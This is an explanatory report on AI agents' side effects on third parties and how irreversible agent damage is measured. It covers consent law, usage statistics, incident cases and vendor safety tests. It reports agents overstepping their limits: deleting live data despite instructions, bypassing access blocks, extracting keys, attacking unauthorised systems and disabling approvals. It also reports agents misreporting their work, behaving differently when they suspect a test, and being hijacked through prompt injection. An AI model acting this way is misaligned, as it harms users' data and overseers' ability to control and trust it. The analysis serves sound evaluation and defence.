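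Both methods send their questions to the user. That works if the user owns the boxes and knows what is in them, but the secretary has no authority to give access to a neighbour's medical details. The obvious change is to record whose permission each feature needs and ask that person. Pruning would then spare residents pointless requests, since nobody would be asked about phone numbers if no version of the site would show them.

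The method would still assume that each answer is independent of the others, though a resident may accept a photograph or an address but not both. It would also protect only the features on the list, so if nobody listed "patterns of absence" as something the site might reveal, the agent would not know to ask about them.

### What the law requires

Existing law gives affected people some of these powers, but mostly for particular situations. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which covers dealings with an "electronic agent", meaning a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Section 10 lets individuals escape the effect of their own error if the other side's program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, and a contract cannot remove this right. To use it, they must promptly report the error once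 they discover it, take reasonable steps to return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from what they received.

The section would help a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 into a seller's ordering agent that has no confirmation step, but its wording doesn't cover an error by the shopper's own agent. It also doesn't help the neighbours, who made no error and entered no transaction.

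The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits the neighbourhood's problem more closely. When consent is the legal basis for using personal data, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The regulation's preamble says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Information about health, such as the carer's visits, normally needs explicit consent or another specific exception. An organisation can sometimes publish ordinary personal data without consent if its legitimate interests outweigh those of the people concerned, who then have a right to object. The exemption for purely personal or household activity would probably not cover the secretary. In 2003, the EU's Court of Justice refused a similar exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues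 on a web page, including one colleague's injured foot.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An agent that refused someone a tenancy could fall under this article. Publishing a record may not count as a decision about anyone, and if the secretary genuinely reviews each entry, the processing is no longer solely automated. An approval gate for the user can therefore remove a right that other people would otherwise have.

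The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment has to identify who is likely to be affected, what harm they may suffer, and how they can complain. The assessment doesn't require their consent, and a residents' website probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, so the dates and wording in force may have changed.

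Agency law, the law governing people who act for others, could hold users responsible for what their agents do. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that computer scientists usually consider only the agent and its user, whereas agency law also protects third parties who deal with the agent. For instance, human agents implicitly guarantee that they have the authority they claim. If users could keep the gains from an agent's deals but refuse to bear the losses, nobody would want to deal with agents.

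Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject the proposal to treat AI agents like human agents under the law. Because software doesn't respond to penalties, they use agency law to identify harms and look for technical ways to prevent them, such as limits in the interfaces through which agents reach other services. They also want developers to train agents in duties of loyalty. Courts can hold companies responsible without settling whether software is an agent. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada negligent and ordered it to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

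These rules work best for people who deal with the agent and can show a loss. Employers are also liable for many wrongs their employees commit against strangers, and a similar rule for AI agents would help bystanders. But it would apply only after the harm had happened, and an agent's loyalty to its user could make things worse for neighbours whose interests conflict with the user's.

### Objections to asking

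Many actions affect too many people for an agent to ask each one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a single task may set off a cascade of smaller actions and retries, each exposing different data to different parties. But some people are only slightly affected, and most steps in a cascade need no one's consent. The agent can leave out whatever it has no permission to use, ask about the few serious effects that remain, and pass decisions that affect a whole town to an elected body. If it still cannot ask the people who would be badly harmed, their number is a reason not to act, since harming a thousand people is no easier to justify than harming ten.

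A requirement for unanimous consent would also let one person block a large benefit. If each of the 200 people has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is only about 13%. Often the action can be divided so that one person's refusal removes only their record from the site. When it can't be divided, limiting the veto to people facing severe harm helps. If there are five such people, the chance that nobody refuses rises to 95%. Some benefits will justify overriding a refusal, as when a flood map could save lives, but representatives with public authority, not the agent or its user, should make that decision and compensate whoever loses by it.

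Future people can't give consent. Someone who buys a house on the street in 2040, for example, may find its history of flooding and feuds online. Considerate agents can take future people's interests into account, because their value functions can represent people who don't exist yet, just as they represent the next cook, but this isn't consent. The association can also leave future residents a choice by making the site expire every two years unless the residents at the time renew it. Expiry doesn't remove copies of the site, which is a reason to be stricter about personal details than about flood dates.

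Presumed consent is the most dangerous answer to these difficulties, because an agent can always claim that people would have agreed, but banning it would be wrong. In the vat world of Tong and colleagues, an agent penalised only for side effects left the vat intact, rescuing the trapped person in just 0.3% of runs. An agent that also imagined itself in the person's position nearly always rescued them. Doctors similarly presume consent when they treat unconscious patients.

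The rescue is justified because the person can't answer, waiting would harm them, and the act is for their own benefit. An operator can require an agent to record evidence for each of these conditions before it presumes consent, and to tell the person as soon as possible afterwards. For most residents, the neighbourhood website meets none of the conditions. They can answer a letter, launching the site a month late would do no serious harm, and the secretary wants it online more than anyone else does.

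## Measuring how often agents cause irreversible damage

Evidence about irreversible damage comes from records of ordinary use, incident reports, and tests that developers run before releasing a model. Usage records show how often agents take irreversible actions, but most of those actions are presumably what the user wanted. Incident reports describe real damage, but not how many agents worked without causing any. Tests can count both harmful and harmless runs, but only in situations that someone thought to include.

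### Irreversible actions in ordinary use

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of these calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible. About 80% of all calls in the sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

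Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most such emails do no harm. The 0.8% rate of irreversible calls therefore measures how often agents could do irreversible damage, not how often they do it. But if that rate applied to a typical coding session of 40 calls, and irreversible calls occurred at random, about 27% of sessions would contain at least one.

The three headline figures don't show how many of the irreversible calls lacked a safeguard. If irreversible calls had safeguards as often as other calls, about 1,600 of the 8,000 would have had none. The real number could be lower, because developers may take more care with tools that send messages or delete data. It could also be higher, because Claude classified the calls and tended to overcount human involvement.

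The classification is also a weak point for the 0.8% figure. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data, although they checked the method against internal data where possible. Because irreversible calls are rare, even small error rates can change the figure a lot. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.4% of reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 would be mistakes. If it made no such mistakes but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true rate would be 1.6%.

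Anthropic also had to examine calls one at a time because it couldn't reliably link them into sessions. A classifier given a single deletion usually can't determine whether a backup exists, or whether another agent has just deleted the only other copy. It also can't distinguish real use from tests, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest calls in its sample, such as attempts to steal access keys, came from security tests.

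Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a change. If 0.2% of coding calls and 1.4% of all others were irreversible, the average would still be 0.8%, but a call outside coding would be seven times as likely to be irreversible. The sampling method also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose a coding agent makes 500 reversible edits while an office agent makes five calls, one of which sends an email. Only 0.2% of their combined calls would be irreversible, even though one of the two agents did something irreversible.

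The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and people have used agents more since then. Anthropic's later study, which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, mainly examines how well people direct coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. The number of irreversible calls has probably grown, even if their rate has stayed the same.

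### Three reported losses

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing was to change, but the agent deleted his live database. It then told him that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and in a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that "the rollback did work".

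Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases addresses the main gap, since the code freeze was only an instruction and the agent still had the access it needed to break it. The agent's false statement about the rollback was also dangerous, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data or overwritten it while trying to rebuild.

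The second loss was larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) describes the deletion as alleged. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives more of the developer's account.

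The developer was repairing software that analyses past stock options data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten repair jobs went well. The eleventh required the agent to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the live files. While clearing out the old test copy, the agent followed the links and deleted live files. It deleted about 55,550 files in total, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

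The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored copies and the history needed to restore them were gone. Neither article reports a recovery. As other Reddit users pointed out, a copy on another machine, out of the agent's reach, would have limited the loss. A cleanup script that did not follow pointers would have prevented the deletion.

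The ten successful jobs were poor evidence that the eleventh was safe. If none of them involved deleting a folder full of pointers, running more jobs like them would not have revealed the problem.

The third case shows how a false or doubtful report can enter the record. On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* cited unnamed sources who said that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the claim that the production company had given the agent access to its server and that hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown". On the same day, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated AI's role as disputed.

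TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, that no AI was involved, and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the series again, but the launch has moved to 2027. The original story, which blamed an AI agent, had already spread widely by the time TV4 reported its findings. Tom's Hardware still blamed an agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (2026), although the article included TV4's denial.

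TV4 commissioned the show it investigated, so its finding is not independent. But a named executive vouches for the finding, whereas the claim about AI comes from anonymous sources. The case should not count as damage by an agent unless better evidence appears.

| Case | Who confirmed it | What came back | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The user and Replit's chief executive | The database, through a rollback | Separate test and live databases |
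| Claude Code, September 2026 | Only the developer, in a post since removed | Nothing, as far as the articles report | A copy out of the agent's reach, and a check for pointers |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | TV4 confirmed the loss but denied that AI was involved | The raw footage, but not the edit | A working backup |

### Smaller losses and failed recoveries

Many other reports come from individual users, and few have outside confirmation. Vanlightly recounts that shortly after the Replit deletion, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was trying it out. In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* described an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Another Tom's Hardware article, *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory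 while testing deletion safeguards*, described a deletion that happened while the developer was testing protections against such losses.

These agents seem to have made much the same mistake as the one at PocketOS, which mistook live data for something disposable. Whether users recovered their data depended mostly on precautions they had taken beforehand. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user recovered a deleted folder from a separate storage device that kept its own copies. Another user lost about 240 GB after giving the agent full access to the computer, and tried four recovery programs without success.

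Ordinary recovery tools often fail after an agent deletes files. Agents usually delete files by command, which can bypass the Recycle Bin, as a user of Google's Antigravity agent reported in *CRITICAL BUG: Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive*. A reply in *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything* explains that recovery is much less likely on solid-state drives than on older hard disks. The reason is TRIM, a function the computer uses to identify free space so that the drive can clear it. On most modern laptops, it is therefore unsafe to assume that deleted files can be recovered.

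### What incident databases can count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Each entry includes a summary and a reason for its classification, but software writes both, and they can be wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), for example, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered his data.

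The monitor also covers hazards, which are events that could lead to harm but have not yet done so. For example, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is about a model launch. Anyone counting damage has to read the entries and remove those that describe no damage. The total also depends on how much journalists cover the subject.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so its list is best used as a set of leads to check one by one. The academic collection of 290 reports of damaged files, mentioned earlier, is more useful for identifying which safeguards were missing, but neither source gives a rate.

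Calculating a rate from a collection of incidents also requires knowing how many tasks agents completed without harm. If reports double in a year while use grows fivefold, the rate per task falls by 60%, even though headlines give the impression that agents are getting worse. Reports could also double because more victims have learned where to report damage.

The public record also consists mostly of deletions, because a missing database is hard to overlook. People affected by a disclosure or a changed default may never learn of it, so both could be more common than deletions and still rarely appear in the record.

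### OpenAI's tests of destructive actions

Early tests for side effects used very simple worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), and later SafeLife, scored agents on a hidden measure of what they had done to the grid. In 2023, ToolEmu tested agents on tasks closer to office work. It used a language model to imitate the tools an agent called, so researchers could test risky tasks without risking real damage.

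Developers now publish results for agents in realistic workplaces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes tasks in applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The instructions are ambiguous, the files and contacts are easy to confuse, and the permissions are complicated, but each task can be completed safely.

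OpenAI compared Astra with three earlier models. It ran each model first without and then with a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user. Users get the policy by default. The table shows the results for Astra and one of the earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Unintended outcome | Sol alone | Astra alone | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
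| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaving without permission | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Without the policy, Astra's overall rate was about four-fifths lower than Sol's. It was also much lower than the rates for the other two models, GPT-5.6 Luna (19.7%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (13.5%).

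Despite the good result in the row for destructive actions, Astra still leaked data and sent messages to outsiders, which nobody can reliably take back. The policy made no real difference to Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. An agent has no reason to stop and ask if it doesn't realise it is about to disclose something.

The rates are for deliberately difficult tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in an ordinary office. They also appear to have different denominators. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions is twice its overall rate, which is possible only if OpenAI calculated it from a smaller set of tasks in which a transaction could occur.

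### Agents that work around a block

A safeguard that refuses a destructive call works only if the agent accepts the refusal. OpenAI now tests whether agents try to get around barriers, as the PocketOS agent did. In one test, an agent doing office work runs into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. OpenAI found that Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19%.

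Agents respected an explicit refusal more often. When the model that reviews Codex's actions had just rejected a request, Sol tried again or got around the rejection in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also gave both models very hard security puzzles and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that they had no permission to attack. Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

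The zeros are limited evidence. OpenAI warns that the puzzle test covers only two planted systems and an unusual kind of task. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also put Astra in simulated security challenges, but with internet access apparently left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside projects, in some cases by inventing identities to win their developers' trust. It did so in two of 500 runs where the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly. Stating the scope clearly therefore removed most of the behaviour, as it did in the permission tests by Yang and colleagues.

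Attackers can also cause damage through an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page, so an agent that never deletes anything by mistake may still destroy data. Gray Swan, a security testing company, used 1,810 of these attacks, some of them meant to destroy data. With 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra with its safeguards, and 27.0% against Sol.

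### Replaying real work

To estimate how Astra would behave in everyday use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last step and had Astra redo that step. A language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading private data to an unapproved service.

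Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. These rates are the closest counterpart to Anthropic's field figure, but Anthropic counted irreversible actions regardless of whether anyone objected to them, while OpenAI counted objectionable actions, including reversible ones. At Astra's rate, a company running 1,000 similar tasks a day would see a level 3 action about once every day and a half.

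OpenAI's examples are mostly about access. When asked to look into duplicate notifications, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. When asked to set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests, it gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement that each action be approved. The helper would have kept running with those settings until somebody noticed, so this example is both a changed default and a risk of later damage.

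The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the genuine recording from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But simulated tools can reproduce only the hazards that the simulating model has information about. If the reconstructed files had lacked the developer's 614 pointers, a simulated cleanup would have finished without a problem.

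### How to judge a test

A damage rate means little without a completion rate, because an agent that refuses every request never deletes anything. In OpenAI's test of refused requests, an agent passes if it ends the task, so one that always gave up would get a perfect score. The workplace results have the same problem, because OpenAI lists the unintended outcomes without showing how many tasks each model finished or how often it stopped for no good reason. For the puzzle test, OpenAI does report that Astra solved 1.3% of the puzzles legitimately, so it had not just stopped trying.

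A good test pairs each trap with a similar task in which the same action is correct. For example, an agent might have to delete a folder that is a duplicate and keep one that only looks like a duplicate. With 50 such pairs, an agent that deletes everything would complete all 50 legitimate tasks but destroy 50 folders that people needed, while an agent that deletes nothing would do no damage but complete no legitimate tasks. Only an agent that checks before deleting can complete the tasks and avoid the damage. Without such pairs, a benchmark may reward inaction, as seems to have happened when POLAR refused nearly every change on the airline tasks and its score went up.

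The range of harms a test covers matters as much as its score. OpenAI's workplace test covers payments, leaks and weakened security as well as deletion, which is a broader range than most of the incident record covers. It has no category for leaving people with a false belief or for changing a default that then applies to other people. A tester could cover part of this gap by comparing access rights and defaults before and after the task and checking whether the user requested each change.

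Some tests judge only the transcript of what the agent wrote and which calls it made, so they can miss damage. In the case of the 48,000 files, the transcript might have shown a routine command to clear a test folder, and the loss would have been visible only on the disk. Agents also misreport their own work. OpenAI found that Sol and Astra both misrepresented what they had done on coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into false claims, Sol four times as often as Astra. A sound test compares the whole system before and after the agent runs, including places the agent had no reason to touch, and allows enough time for delayed effects such as automatic payments to appear.

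Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original recordings. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This supports the comparison between the two models, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The check is also less reliable because OpenAI found that Astra controls what appears in its reasoning better than Sol does.

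Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found suspicion of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. Suspicion could distort the results in either direction, because a model may behave better if it thinks someone is grading it, or more carelessly if it thinks nothing is real. The UK institute could not tell how much Astra's attacks depended on a belief that the targets were simulated.

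Finally, the number of runs limits how low a damage rate a test can establish. If an agent does no damage in n independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, or 1% after 300 runs. To show that an agent destroys a live database less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without such a failure, all similar to the real work. Comparisons over time also need care because tests change. OpenAI revised some of Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of publishing the results, so the trend is most reliable among models in the same table.

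### A checklist for outsiders

A customer, insurer or regulator usually has to judge a particular deployment, and the model is only one part of it. Even a model that caused no damage in tests needs working backups, and a worse model may be safe enough if it can't reach anything important. Monitoring can also help. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's monitor can pause or stop an agent that makes destructive changes nobody requested. But a monitor that takes two minutes to react would not have saved any of the 48,218 files.

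The questions below concern things that an operator can show as well as describe.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | A list of its permissions, including any keys stored in files it can read | An agent meant for testing can reach live data |
| Which of its actions can nobody undo? | A list that includes messages, disclosures and access changes | The list covers only deletion |
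| Can the operator restore what the agent deletes? | The date and duration of the last full practice restoration | The agent can delete the backups, or nobody has tried to restore one |
| What stops an irreversible call? | A demonstration in which software blocks one | The only barrier is a sentence in the agent's instructions |
| How quickly can someone stop the agent? | A timed drill | Stopping it takes longer than the damage would |
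| How do other affected people find out and object? | A sample notice and a contact who can reverse the change | Only the user receives notices |
| How did the agent do in tests? | Rates of damage, completion and needless refusal, with the number of runs and a check of the final state | A single percentage, or a zero from a few dozen runs |
| What has gone wrong since launch? | A log of incidents and near misses, along with the total number of tasks | The operator reports no incidents but keeps no log |
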